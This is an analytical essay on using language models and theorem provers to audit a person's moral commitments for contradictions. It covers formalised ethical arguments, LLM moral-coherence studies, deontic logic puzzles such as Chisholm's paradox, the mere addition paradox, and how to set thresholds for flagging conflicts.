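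Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo also took a long time to understand the prover's refutation, which they had to reconstruct in the proof assistant Isabelle. The user of an argument auditor will not do that, so she needs an explanation in English, closer to the eight lines above.

Scott's version has another odd consequence, known as modal collapse: whatever is true is necessarily true. A consistency check on the axioms alone would pass them, because modal collapse isn't itself a contradiction. It produces one only when someone adds the belief that some things could have been different. An auditor can therefore miss a serious problem because the person never wrote down the obvious belief that her principles conflict with.

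*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) has since turned this work into a test for provers, with 294 theorems taken from the arguments. Six provers together proved 227 of the theorems within ten seconds and 232 within a minute. None proved any of 45 further statements that earlier work had refuted or left open. But the results depended heavily on settings: one prover, Zipperposition, proved 101 theorems in a single mode and 213 with the mix of strategies its developers recommend. An auditor's prover may therefore miss a contradiction just because of its settings.

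In 2018, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded an ethical theory, Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, in Isabelle. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that acting requires, must therefore claim a right to them, and must grant the same right to every other agent or else contradict herself. If Gewirth was right, Klincewicz's racist John, whose view seemed consistent, contradicts himself whenever he acts, and an auditor could point out the contradiction to him.

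The machine-checked proof derives Gewirth's principle, but it relies on assumptions about what words such as "good" mean. Many of Gewirth's critics accept that they need their freedom but deny that this gives them a right to it. A proof that assumes a link between needing and having a right won't persuade them, and John could reject the link too. The formal version gives him a list of the assumptions, so he can see which ones he has to reject.

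### A model translates and a prover checks

Philosophers and logicians did these translations by hand. An auditor for ordinary people would need a language model to do the translating and a prover to catch the errors that language models make in long chains of reasoning.

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system like this, called Logic-Explainer. Given a sentence such as "I crushed the frog", GPT-3.5 generates relevant facts and predicts which moral norm the act violates. It then translates the facts into the logic programming language Prolog, and a solver tries to derive a violation from them. If the solver derives the violation that the model predicted, the explanation counts as valid. Otherwise, the system keeps only the facts that the solver used, prompts the model for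 missing premises and a new prediction, and runs the solver again.

The test used 166 easy statements and 145 hard ones. Before any refinement, 40.4% of the explanations for easy statements and 31.7% of those for hard statements were valid. After three rounds of refinement, 65.1% and 55.2% were valid. Among the valid explanations for easy statements, the share that contained unnecessary facts fell from 86.6% to 4.6%.

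The moral verdicts hardly improved. Accuracy at naming the right violation rose from 0.545 to 0.576 on the easy statements and from 0.541 to 0.591 on the hard ones. This makes sense because "valid" here means only that the solver's answer matches the model's, and both can be wrong.

Logic-Explainer also has built-in moral rules. One is that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care, which, read literally, would make a vet's surgery a violation. The solver requires a similarity score of 0.5 to match two terms, and "pushing force" and "physical harm" score 0.823, so pushing a cat off a keyboard would also be a violation. An auditor could use the same loop with the person's own commitments in place of the built-in rules, but it would still have to decide which terms to treat as equivalent.

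GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but Ryu and colleagues' engine and Feng and Hunter's pipeline, both from 2026, still combine a language model with automated logic. An auditor can't copy Logic-Explainer's loop exactly, though. Retrying until a proof works is reasonable when the goal is to explain a verdict, but an auditor that kept revising its translation until it found a contradiction would eventually find one in anybody's views. It should have the person confirm the translation before running the prover.

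### What the prover can't check

The reliability of a proof depends on how accurately the statements were translated into symbols. Suppose our person had worded B as "buying factory-farmed meat keeps animals in misery". If the auditor used one symbol for "misery" and another for "serious suffering", the prover would find no conflict among A, B, C and D.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe two ways a formal theory can fail to match what a speaker means. It can be too loose and allow readings she never intended. Their example is "Nemo lives in the bucket", which can stay consistent even if Nemo is a fish and "the bucket" is a dry cage. It can also be too tight and rule out readings she did intend, which they consider the more serious fault because the program will then draw inferences she would reject. An auditor can therefore miss contradictions if the theory is too loose, or report contradictions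 that aren't in the speaker's view if it is too tight. They concede that no program can verify whether a theory matches a speaker's tacit understanding.

Benzmüller's 2026 project shows how much work a careful translation takes even when both languages are formal. He moved the arguments about God from Isabelle to another proof assistant, Lean. A tool compared 548 pairs of statements and found each pair identical in structure, and each proof assistant separately confirmed how the tool had read the brackets in 417 of them. Even so, he doesn't claim that the two versions have the same semantics. This kind of check can't be run on a translation from ordinary English, such as a formal version of "fur is wrong".

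### Contradictions in models' own answers

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) applied this kind of translation to moral answers written by language models. They wanted to find out whether a model contradicts itself when it reasons within a single school of ethics.

They wrote four scenarios. In one, a mother with late-stage dementia asks every morning where her dead husband is, and you tell her he is at the grocery store. The others are about library funding, a choice between two hospital programmes, and an employee who has repeatedly broken company rules. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the style of deontology (which judges acts by duties), utilitarianism (by outcomes) and virtue ethics (by character).

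Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B each answered all 36 prompts. Agents running on Google's Gemini, working with human annotators, translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for necessity and possibility and, in this case, obligation. The researchers then compared each model's three answers within a scenario and school, two at a time. That gives nine pairs for each combination of scenario and school, and their published fractions work out to these numbers of conflicting pairs:

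| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a mother with dementia | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Library funding | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Hospital programmes | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Firing an employee | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The abstract gives contradiction rates of "up to 78%", which is the rate in the table's top-left cell, where 7 of 9 pairs conflict. Across the whole table, 19 of 108 pairs conflict, or about 18%, and ten of those 19 are from Llama.

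Even 18% is probably too high. Nokhiz and colleagues intended the three prompts in each group to differ only in phrasing, but some differ in substance. In one library prompt, funding small rural branches does more good than adding convenience for city dwellers. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A perfectly consistent utilitarian should answer these two prompts differently because the facts differ.

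The translations cause more trouble. In one of Llama's answers about the mother, whether the lie is right depends on "the motivations and consequences". In another, it depends on weighing honesty against protecting her, and on the long-term consequences. Most readers would say these answers roughly agree. The translation turns "depends on" into "if and only if", which implies that a statement about motives and consequences is true exactly when a statement about an obligation to weigh things up is true. The researchers count this as a conflict because the two statements don't mean the same thing. But statements with different meanings can both be true, and a prover would find no contradiction here.

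In the library case, one of Llama's answers describes funding the smaller branches as "morally justifiable" and later as a "morally correct decision". According to another answer, favouring the busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable". Two options can both be justifiable, so the contradiction appears only because the translation makes funding the smaller branches an obligation.

The example for virtue ethics has the same problem. In one answer, firing the employee may be the only right option if the company values strict rules, while in the other it is crucial to explore alternatives before deciding. The analysis assumes that under a strict policy nobody explores alternatives, but a manager can look for alternatives, find none and fire the employee. The results also list no conflict for Llama in this scenario under virtue ethics, although the worked example is a pair of Llama's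 answers.

All three worked examples depend on the translation. The study suggests that small models shift their emphasis when the prompt's emphasis shifts, which affects how stable a model's flags are. But if a person had given these answers, an auditor built this way would have flagged her three times for things she didn't say.

### Tests of moral reasoning

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) presents a benchmark that is closer to an auditor's work. GPT-4o models wrote moral dilemmas, derived a principle for each from a value such as loyalty or sanctity, and then wrote arguments that an action satisfied the principle and arguments that it violated the principle. In one case, a doctor helps a terminally ill patient to die, and the principle is to uphold the sanctity of life. Human judges marked each argument as correct or incorrect. The models being tested had to mark the same arguments and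 write their own. Separate tasks covered deriving the principles.

The best of 18 open models, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored 62.19 out of 100 overall. Models reached at most 70.7% accuracy when marking arguments about whether an action fits a principle, a task with only two possible answers. The best score for writing such arguments was 98.1%. This difference matters because an auditor mostly has to catch bad arguments, but its true size is unclear because the classifier that graded the written arguments was right only 75% of the time on its own test. The benchmark also left out closed models and reasoning models, so it doesn't show what the best systems could do even in 2025.

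*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested nine larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 dilemmas without a clearly right answer. After a model gave its verdict, Claude identified the type of argument the model had used, such as an argument from consequences, and produced the critical questions for that type, which the model had to answer. Claude and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the model's claims were reasonable to believe, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion. Where possible, the study ran this procedure separately on the reasoning before the verdict and the justification after it, which gave 6,778 scored results.

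The judges found at least one failure in 18.2% of the results. The rate was 1.0% for GPT-5.4, 54.8% for Claude and 50.6% for Llama 3.3, which often did not use the required answer format. GPT-5.4 was both a judge and the best performer, which may have biased the judging. However, it and Claude agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, and humans decided the cases where they disagreed.

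Only 2.1% of the results got the lowest score for stability, which the judges gave when a model contradicted itself or abandoned its original argument. Far more often, the models hedged under questioning, using words like "might" and "perhaps", until their claims no longer supported the verdict. Henselmans and colleagues point out that their scoring can't distinguish an evasive retreat from a sensible one. An auditor shouldn't flag hedging as a contradiction, since a person who says "perhaps I was wrong about the bullfight" is reconsidering her view, which is what the audit is meant to encourage. It also shouldn't score whether her claims are reasonable to believe, because that goes beyond logic.

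Every model they could compare switched to a different type of argument between its reasoning and its justification on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, which may be their most useful result for an auditor. When a model explains why it flagged a contradiction, the explanation may not describe how it found the problem. A proof that the person can follow avoids this difficulty, because she can check it regardless of how the model reached it.

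The 2.1% covers contradictions within one exchange, where a model can see what it has already written. Models seem to do worse across separate questions. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, describes a test his lab built from "ladders" of seven statements, each a bit better than the one before. A ladder might start with rescuing ten dogs, then twenty, and so on. If a model thinks rescuing twenty dogs is better than rescuing ten, it should choose twenty over an unrelated good at least as often as it chooses ten. When the models compared statements within a ladder, they got the order right about 97% of the time. But when they compared each statement with 30 unrelated ones, the best models scored only 70% to 80% for coherence, against 10% for a model without the later stages of training. (Lazar defines the score as the share of violations, but he clearly treats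 higher as better.) As with A to F, each choice looks fine on its own, and the fault appears only when several are combined.

Lazar is much more positive about single cases, and thinks moral reasoning about short written scenarios is "either solved or solvable". In an earlier test, the best models scored about 60% to 70% against criteria that philosophers had written. When his lab gave models the philosophers' instructions and had them write the criteria, the results matched the philosophers' versions by up to 89%.

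None of these studies gave a model a person's commitments and counted how many of the conflicts among them it found. That test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could hide minimal conflict sets of known sizes among harmless statements, use a solver to confirm there are no others, and measure how quickly detection falls as the sets grow from two statements to four or eight.

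## What counts as an inconsistency in a moral view

A solver can only find conflicts relative to a logic that somebody has chosen. For A, B, C and D, the choice hardly matters. But people also call a moral view inconsistent when it contains two duties that nobody could carry out together, when it treats similar cases differently, or when it appeals to more than one basic value. Each of these charges depends more on moral judgment than the one before, and an auditor that reported them all as logical faults would be taking sides in ethical disputes.

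### Plain contradiction

A, B, C and D plainly contradict each other because they can't all be true, no matter what morality requires. An auditor doesn't need moral opinions to report this.

Inconsistency is hard to judge when it's unclear whether a rule holds always or only usually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which Cephalus says that justice means speaking the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates asks about returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who is no longer in his right mind. If "pay your debts" has no exceptions, Cephalus can't consistently agree that you should keep the weapon. He can if the rule is a generalization like "dogs have four legs", which a three-legged dog doesn't refute.

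If the person who accepts A to F says she meant A in this looser way, both of her conflicts disappear, because meat and bullfights could be exceptions. The auditor can still ask what makes them exceptions, but that question is about whether she treats like cases alike, and her answer may be a moral view that logic cannot test.

### Conflicting duties

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student believed that he ought to go and fight the Germans and that he ought to stay with his mother, who had no other consolation, but he couldn't do both.

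His beliefs don't contradict each other as they stand. The contradictory of "he ought to stay" is "it is not the case that he ought to stay", and he never says that. To get a contradiction, the auditor needs some deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The best-known version, standard deontic logic, writes O*p* for "it ought to be that *p*" and includes an axiom called D:

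¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*)

In words, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. With D and one other principle, the student's beliefs lead to a contradiction:

| Line | Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He ought to stay. | His belief |
| 2 | He ought to fight. | His belief |
| 3 | If he fights, he does not stay. | The facts |
| 4 | If he ought to do something, he ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. | Deontic logic |
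| 5 | He ought not to stay. | Lines 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | It can't be that he ought to stay and ought not to stay. | Axiom D |

Lines 1 and 5 together contradict line 6, so an auditor that used this logic would tell the student that he was confused. It would say the same to anyone who believes in real moral dilemmas, in which a person ought to do each of two things but can't do both, and neither duty overrides the other.

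*Deontic Logic* explains that, in the logic's semantics, something ought to be the case if it is true in every world that the norms in force allow. If there is at least one such world, *p* and not-*p* can't both be true in it, so they can't both be obligatory. D therefore assumes that it is always possible to satisfy all the norms together, which people who believe in dilemmas deny.

One of them was Bernard Williams, whose *Ethical consistency* (first published in 1965) compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and desire. If I believe a train leaves at five and notice that I also believe it leaves at six, I have to doubt at least one of these beliefs. If I want both to go to sea and to stay at home, finding out that I can't do both doesn't weaken either desire. Williams thought duties were more like desires in this respect. The duty that the student doesn't act on may survive as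 regret, even if he is sure he acted for the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he later argued that rationality requires us to see conflicts of belief, but not ethical conflicts, as ultimately eliminable.

Williams mainly objected to a different way of deriving the contradiction. If the student ought to stay and ought to fight, then he ought to do both, a step logicians call agglomeration. But "ought" implies "can", and he can't do both. Williams rejected agglomeration, so on his view the student ought to do each but has no duty to do both. According to Fives (2024), Williams argued in a 1985 book that what he called the "morality system" adds these principles and so makes moral conflicts look inconsistent.

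Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) argued that moral rules can produce dilemmas and still be consistent. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. Her example was a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules clash when a red ace meets a black two, but they are consistent because the cards might fall so that no such clash occurs. By the same test, "never eat factory-farmed meat" and "always eat what your host serves" are consistent, because it is possible that no host ever serves factory-farmed meat.

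Williams also thought that moral conflicts depend on how the world happens to be. Beirlaen (2011) points out in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* that Williams distinguished these conflicts from principles that no possible world could satisfy, using blood sports and fox-hunting as his example. An auditor that followed Williams and Marcus would report clashes between such principles but not conflicts that depend on circumstances.

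But knowing that your duties would be compatible in some other world is little help. A defence lawyer has a duty to keep her client's secrets and to be candid with the court, and she can't do both when the client lies under oath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that philosophers such as Kant and Mill probably knew that rules like these aren't strictly inconsistent. They wanted a moral theory to tell people what to do, and a theory that allows dilemmas sometimes tells them to do incompatible things. That is a good reason to want D to be true, but it comes from a view about what morality is for.

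### In defence of the axiom

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, makes a fuller case for D. He first argues that regret is appropriate when something good is lost, even if the person did the right thing, so the student's regret doesn't show that he failed in a duty. Remorse would show that the student thinks he did wrong, but someone who insists that he ought to feel remorse has already assumed that he was in a dilemma.

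McConnell's more original argument is about advice. The student asked for some, and we think that was sensible. But if he knew he was in a real dilemma, he already knew the answer, that he ought to do each of two incompatible things. The same applies to doubt afterwards. If the student had gone to war and his mother had died, he might have wondered for years whether he had done right. On the dilemma view he would have had nothing to wonder about, since he was bound to do something wrong.

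People who believe in genuine moral dilemmas can reply that nobody knows at the time whether a dilemma is real, so it is worth asking others. McConnell answers that if nobody can ever tell, nobody can point to a known example. This is a fair objection, but it only shows that dilemmas would be hard to recognise. McConnell's view has a similar weakness, because he holds that there is a right answer even when we don't know it, and in those cases he can't say what it is.

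The hardest cases for him are ones where a single duty requires two incompatible actions. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie decide which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. The duty to save her son can't override the duty to save her daughter, because they are the same duty. Brink (1994) replies in *Moral conflict and its structure* that in such a conflict the only real obligation is to do one or the other. If Sophie saves either child, she has done everything she ought to do. This sounds right for a stranger who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. The two sides disagree about whether it is the whole truth about Sophie, and I doubt that an axiom can settle that.

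McConnell also concedes the point that matters most for an auditor, which is that saying the same act is required and forbidden "is not logically contradictory, but it does seem strange." So even a defender of D doesn't think the student's view is contradictory in the way that A, B, C and D together are.

An auditor can't just delete D, however, because in every "normal" deontic logic, a family that includes the standard one, a single dilemma makes everything obligatory. If the student ought to stay and ought not to stay, then by agglomeration he ought to do both at once. A contradiction implies every statement, so he also ought to do everything else. Coniglio and Peron (2009) make the same point about classical deontic logics in general, which "trivialize" when obligations conflict.

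Giving up agglomeration as well, as Williams did, prevents this, but Beirlaen thinks rejecting every use of the rule is too crude. Suppose a woman ought to visit or phone her father on his birthday, and ought not to phone him because he is deaf and it upsets him. She should conclude that she ought to visit, and the usual proof uses agglomeration to combine the two duties. Beirlaen proposes a restricted rule instead. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, likes his rule but thinks that even the most sophisticated deontic logic will miss much of how people reason about what to do.

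So the auditor should treat D like any other hidden premise. It could tell the student that his two duties conflict if there is always some way to avoid doing wrong, and ask whether he believes that. It should also ask what he means by "ought". If he only means that he has a strong moral reason to stay and a strong moral reason to fight, there is no contradiction even with D.

### Chisholm's puzzle

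Sometimes standard deontic logic finds a contradiction where nobody thinks there is one. Roderick Chisholm published the first well-known example in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a later version. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. Then:

1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that if you keep your promise, you don't apologise.
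3. If you don't keep your promise, you ought to apologise.
4. You don't keep your promise.

These four statements could describe an ordinary situation. But in standard deontic logic, 1 and 2 imply that you ought not to apologise, while 3 and 4 imply that you ought to. Under axiom D, these two conclusions contradict each other.

Dropping D doesn't help much. You would still have a duty to apologise and a duty not to, a dilemma that the story doesn't contain, and those two duties together would again make everything obligatory. The logic also implies that you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it.

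Rewording 2 or 3 causes another problem by making the reworded statement redundant. If 2 becomes "if you keep your promise, you ought not to apologise", it follows from 4, because in this logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If 3 becomes "it ought to be that if you don't keep your promise, you apologise", it follows from 1 for a similar reason.

The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. Your ideal obligation is to keep your promise and not apologise, but given that you are going to break it, your actual obligation is to apologise. This removes the contradiction, but according to the encyclopedia, "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and it isn't clear which obligation you are supposed to act on.

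Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, use a logic of conditional obligation that ranks possible worlds from better to worse. You ought to apologise, given that you break your promise, if you apologise in all the best worlds where you break it. In the best worlds overall, you keep the promise and have nothing to apologise for. The obligations to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it don't clash, because they apply under different conditions. The weakest system of this kind leaves open whether there are dilemmas. The next strongest adds a conditional version of D, which corresponds to the assumption that there is always a best world among the possible worlds where the condition holds.

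Real moral dilemmas and Chisholm's puzzle need different solutions. Vaz and Maruchi, in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, argue that logics designed to tolerate contradictions suit real dilemmas, where obligations do conflict. They think using such a logic on Chisholm's puzzle is misguided, because the puzzle involves no conflict.

An auditor would face this problem every day, because people constantly say things like "I shouldn't have bought that roast, but now that I have, I shouldn't waste it." An auditor using the wrong logic might flag a contradiction whenever someone tried to make the best of a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists both Sartre's student and Chisholm's puzzle as challenges to standard deontic logic, which suggests that logicians wouldn't automatically accept the program's verdict.

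### Treating like cases differently

Suppose our person thinks buying a ticket to a dogfight is wrong but still accepts E, that buying a ticket to a bullfight is not wrong. The two judgments can both be true, but many people would call her inconsistent unless she could name a morally relevant difference between them.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare argued that moral judgments are universalizable as a matter of logic, meaning that someone who calls one act wrong must also call wrong any act like it in the relevant respects. In his best-known example, a man wants to have his debtor imprisoned, but he himself owes money to somebody else. If he says that his debtor ought to go to prison, he has to accept that he ought to go too, unless he can find a relevant difference. "He is him and I am me" doesn't count, because the difference must lie in a general feature and not in who the people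 are.

This requirement rules out less than it seems to. It is hard to see how one act could be wrong and another not if the two cases share every general feature, but no two real cases do. Bullfights, for example, involve bulls and capes, and dogfights don't. To call someone who judges the two differently inconsistent, the auditor has to make a moral judgment that these differences are irrelevant. Klincewicz's racist John can also pass Hare's test, because being Chinese is a general feature and not a name. Hare would ask John to imagine being Chinese himself, but Hare admitted that a fanatic could pass even that test, such as a Nazi who sincerely agreed that he should die if he turned out to be Jewish.

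Lara and Deckers give an example that shows why nobody can list the relevant features in advance. Geoff grew up eating mussels and thinks eating them is fine. On an island he finds mussel-like animals of a species no one has seen before, and he decides to treat them the same way. They might be like mussels in every way he has thought of. But if they started communicating with him from the pot, he would learn of a difference he hadn't considered.

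Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar's *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012) describes how people reason about like cases. Someone notices that she reacts differently to two cases and looks for a morally relevant difference between them. If she can't find one, she feels pressure to change one of her reactions. Peter Singer's argument about charity works this way. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a pond even if it ruins their shoes, but don't think they must give the price of the shoes to save a child abroad.

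This kind of reasoning suits an auditor because it doesn't have to start from a principle like A. But in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, Paulo (2019) complains that most people who reason from cases don't say clearly how they resolve inconsistencies or derive principles from their judgments. He builds on Campbell and Kumar's model to make the method more explicit. Anyone using a more explicit method still has to decide whether the distance between donor and child matters, and many people sincerely think it does.

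An auditor can avoid most of this by asking the person what the difference is and then testing her answer. Say she replies that bullfighting is a tradition. The auditor can ask about a village where dogfights are a tradition too. If she still objects to those, tradition can't be her whole reason. If she has already claimed that tradition always makes such a fight acceptable, she has contradicted herself in the plain sense, and the auditor has shown this without deciding which differences are relevant.

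Jonathan Dancy would object to the word "always". He is a particularist, meaning he doesn't think morality depends on general principles. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and later work, he argued that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back to you, but it may be no reason at all if I find out you stole it from the library. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an outing, but someone might think the crowd's pleasure makes a bullfight worse.

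If Dancy is right, our person could say, without contradicting herself, that tradition matters for the bullfight but not for the dogfight. On Dancy's view, though, something else about the two cases must explain why tradition matters in only one of them, so the auditor can still ask what it is. But it can't treat her refusal to state a rule as a fault. It is also hard to see why a particularist would accept A without exceptions, and without A neither of the original conflicts exists.

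### More than one basic value

Lara and Deckers describe a person who says that happiness is the *ultimate* criterion, then demands an act out of respect, regardless of its effect on happiness. They would ask him for a "meta-criterion". If he means that only happiness can justify an act in the end, he has contradicted himself and an auditor should tell him. But he can fix this by dropping the word "ultimate", and doesn't need to find a third value above the other two.

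In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, doing good and not harming people. He called them "prima facie" duties because each always counts but another can outweigh it. On this view, a person who appeals to happiness in one case and to respect in another isn't necessarily being inconsistent, since they may just be noticing that different things are at stake.

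Ross also did not think that anyone could put these duties in a fixed order. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, as with the borrowed weapon. But if the harm is slight and the promise is important, keeping the promise may matter more. A meta-criterion that ranked the duties in a fixed order would get one of these cases wrong.

Ross's theory is weak in that it leaves the weighing to judgment. If someone always finds that his duty coincides with what he wanted to do anyway, the theory gives an auditor no formula to check him against. The auditor could still compare his judgments about similar cases and ask him what the difference was. But that is the problem of like cases again, and asking for a master value wouldn't solve it.

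Believing in several values also doesn't commit a person to believing in moral dilemmas. McConnell quotes Ross as saying that if an act were both required and forbidden, "this would be to put an end to all ethical judgment." So an auditor can't infer someone's view of axiom D from her list of values.

### What "better than" assumes

The same question about a single standard comes up when people rank outcomes. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox compares three populations. The numbers here are invented. In Small, 100 people each have a quality of life of 100. Extended has the same 100 people plus another 100 at 60, whose lives are still well worth living. In Equal, there are 200 people at 82. Many people accept three claims about them:

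- Extended is at least as good as Small, because adding lives worth living can't make things worse.
- Equal is better than Extended, because it has the same number of people, a higher average and no inequality.
- Small is better than Equal, because everyone in Small is so much better off.

The third claim matters because we can repeat the same steps. If we accept that Equal is better than Small, we can argue in the same way for a larger and slightly worse-off population, and then another, until we reach an enormous one whose members have lives barely worth living. This last population would then be the best of all, a claim Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion".

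The three claims seem to contradict each other, but only if "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The philosopher Larry Temkin, among others, has proposed giving up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller translated the claims into their logic of conditional obligation and had automated tools check them under different assumptions. They read "X is at least as good as Y" as "if it has to be one of the two, X is permissible". They also tried three rules for deciding what is obligatory:

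| Assumption about the ranking of worlds | Best means at least as good as every rival | Best means that no rival is better | David Lewis's rule, which doesn't assume that there is a best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| No circles of "better than" (acyclicity) | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| "Better than" is transitive, but ties need not be (quasi-transitivity) | Consistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds | Consistent |
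| Ties can fail to carry over because small differences go unnoticed (interval order) | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| "At least as good as" is transitive | Inconsistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds | Inconsistent |
| Transitive, and any two worlds can be compared | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Small is better than Equal, Equal is better than Extended, and Extended is exactly as good as Small. These rankings satisfy acyclicity because the tie keeps them from forming a circle of "better than". If someone thinks the extra hundred lives make Extended strictly better than Small, the rankings do form a circle.

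Quasi-transitivity can help because the logic ranks possible worlds, not populations, and the same population can exist in many worlds. If the logic ranked populations directly, Small being better than Equal and Equal being better than Extended would make Small better than Extended, which contradicts the first claim. I am not sure whether this is a real solution or a loophole. Parent and Benzmüller also write in their summary that quasi-transitivity works whichever rule one uses, but their table of results makes an exception for the second rule when the number of worlds is finite. The tools could confirm that exception only for up to seven worlds, and the general result needed a proof by hand.

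They conclude that someone can avoid the paradox by weakening transitivity instead of rejecting it, and they leave it to philosophers to decide whether this makes the repugnant conclusion more or less persuasive. An auditor has to make the same choice before it can flag anything. If goodness is a single quantity, like length, rankings of it are transitive. But someone who cares about equality, totals and how well the best-off live may weigh these differently in different comparisons, and then her rankings don't follow a single quantity. Lazar's ladder test, which scores language models on how coherently they rank good deeds, also assumes that such rankings should form a single consistent order. That is reasonable to want from a model, but logic alone doesn't require it.

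### Inconsistencies that may be reasonable

Even a plain contradiction is not always worth removing. In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), David Makinson imagined an author who believes every statement in her book and writes in the preface that it no doubt contains some mistakes. Her modesty is sensible, but her beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is correct, the preface is wrong.

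Moral views have the same structure. Suppose our person has fifty moral commitments and is 98% sure of each. If they are independent, the chance that all fifty are true is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so she should believe that at least one is false. Together with the fifty, that belief forms a minimal conflict set of 51. An auditor that flagged this would be correct, but she could resolve the conflict only by claiming to be infallible or by giving up a commitment she has good reason to hold.

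David Christensen concluded in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that logic governs how confident we should be, through the rules of probability, but doesn't require our beliefs to be consistent with each other. The same rules show why her conflicts between fewer statements are more serious. If a set of statements can't all be true, her doubts about them must add up to at least 100%. With 51 statements, she can be about 98% sure of each. With A, B, C and D, she can be at most 75% sure on average, and with A, E and F at most 67%. Admitting that she may be wrong somewhere doesn't justify feeling certain of all four statements about meat.

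More generally, Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic determines what follows from what, but not, by itself, what we should believe. The person in our example doesn't have to accept what A, B and C imply about meat, because she might do better to stop believing A. She also has no reason to infer every trivial consequence of A, such as "either A is true or the moon is made of cheese". If she finds a contradiction but doesn't have time to resolve it or doesn't know how, it may be reasonable to keep the beliefs for now and be careful about what she concludes from them.

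This kind of care isn't possible with a theorem prover that uses classical logic, where contradictory premises imply everything. The prover could derive from A, B, C and D that she ought to open a bullring, even though she has probably held all four for years without wanting to open one.

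## Deciding which problems to raise

Some inconsistencies are reasonable to live with, so an auditor shouldn't raise everything its logic counts as inconsistent. A person's moral views also yield more possible flags than she will ever read, and many will be wrong. The auditor has to decide how sure it must be before raising a conflict, and which conflict to raise first.

### A threshold for twenty commitments

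Suppose she has written down twenty commitments and the auditor compares them in pairs. Comparing pairs misses some conflicts, as A to D showed, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Twenty commitments make 190 pairs. Suppose 5 of these really conflict, and the auditor catches 90% of real conflicts but wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. On average it raises 4.5 correct flags (90% of 5) and 9.25 false ones (5% of 185), so about one in three of its roughly 14 flags is correct.

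The checker sounds accurate but performs poorly because consistent pairs outnumber conflicting ones by 37 to 1, so a small error rate produces more false flags than there are conflicts to find. Someone whose twenty commitments were all consistent would still get nine or ten false flags.

Checking larger groups of commitments produces more false flags. The conflict over meat involves four statements, and twenty commitments contain 4,845 groups of four, so the same 5% error rate would produce about 240 false flags. A solver doesn't make this kind of mistake when it checks formulas, but mistranslating one commitment into a formula can cause several false flags.

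A checker can give each pair a score and flag only the pairs that score above a threshold. Here are three thresholds for the same twenty commitments, with invented error rates:

| Threshold | Real conflicts caught | Other pairs wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share that are right | Conflicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 15% | 33 | 15% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 14 | 33% | 0.5 |
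| High | 60% | 1% | 5 | 62% | 2 |

Raising the threshold from middle to high spares her about seven false flags, but the auditor misses 1.5 more real conflicts. So the high threshold is better unless missing a real conflict is at least about five times as bad as raising a false one.

The same reasoning applies to a single pair. If *p* is the probability that the pair conflicts, the auditor should flag it when *p* × (harm of a miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (harm of a false flag). The threshold for flagging is therefore 50% if the two errors are equally bad, about 17% if a miss is five times as bad as a false flag, and 80% if a false flag is four times as bad as a miss.

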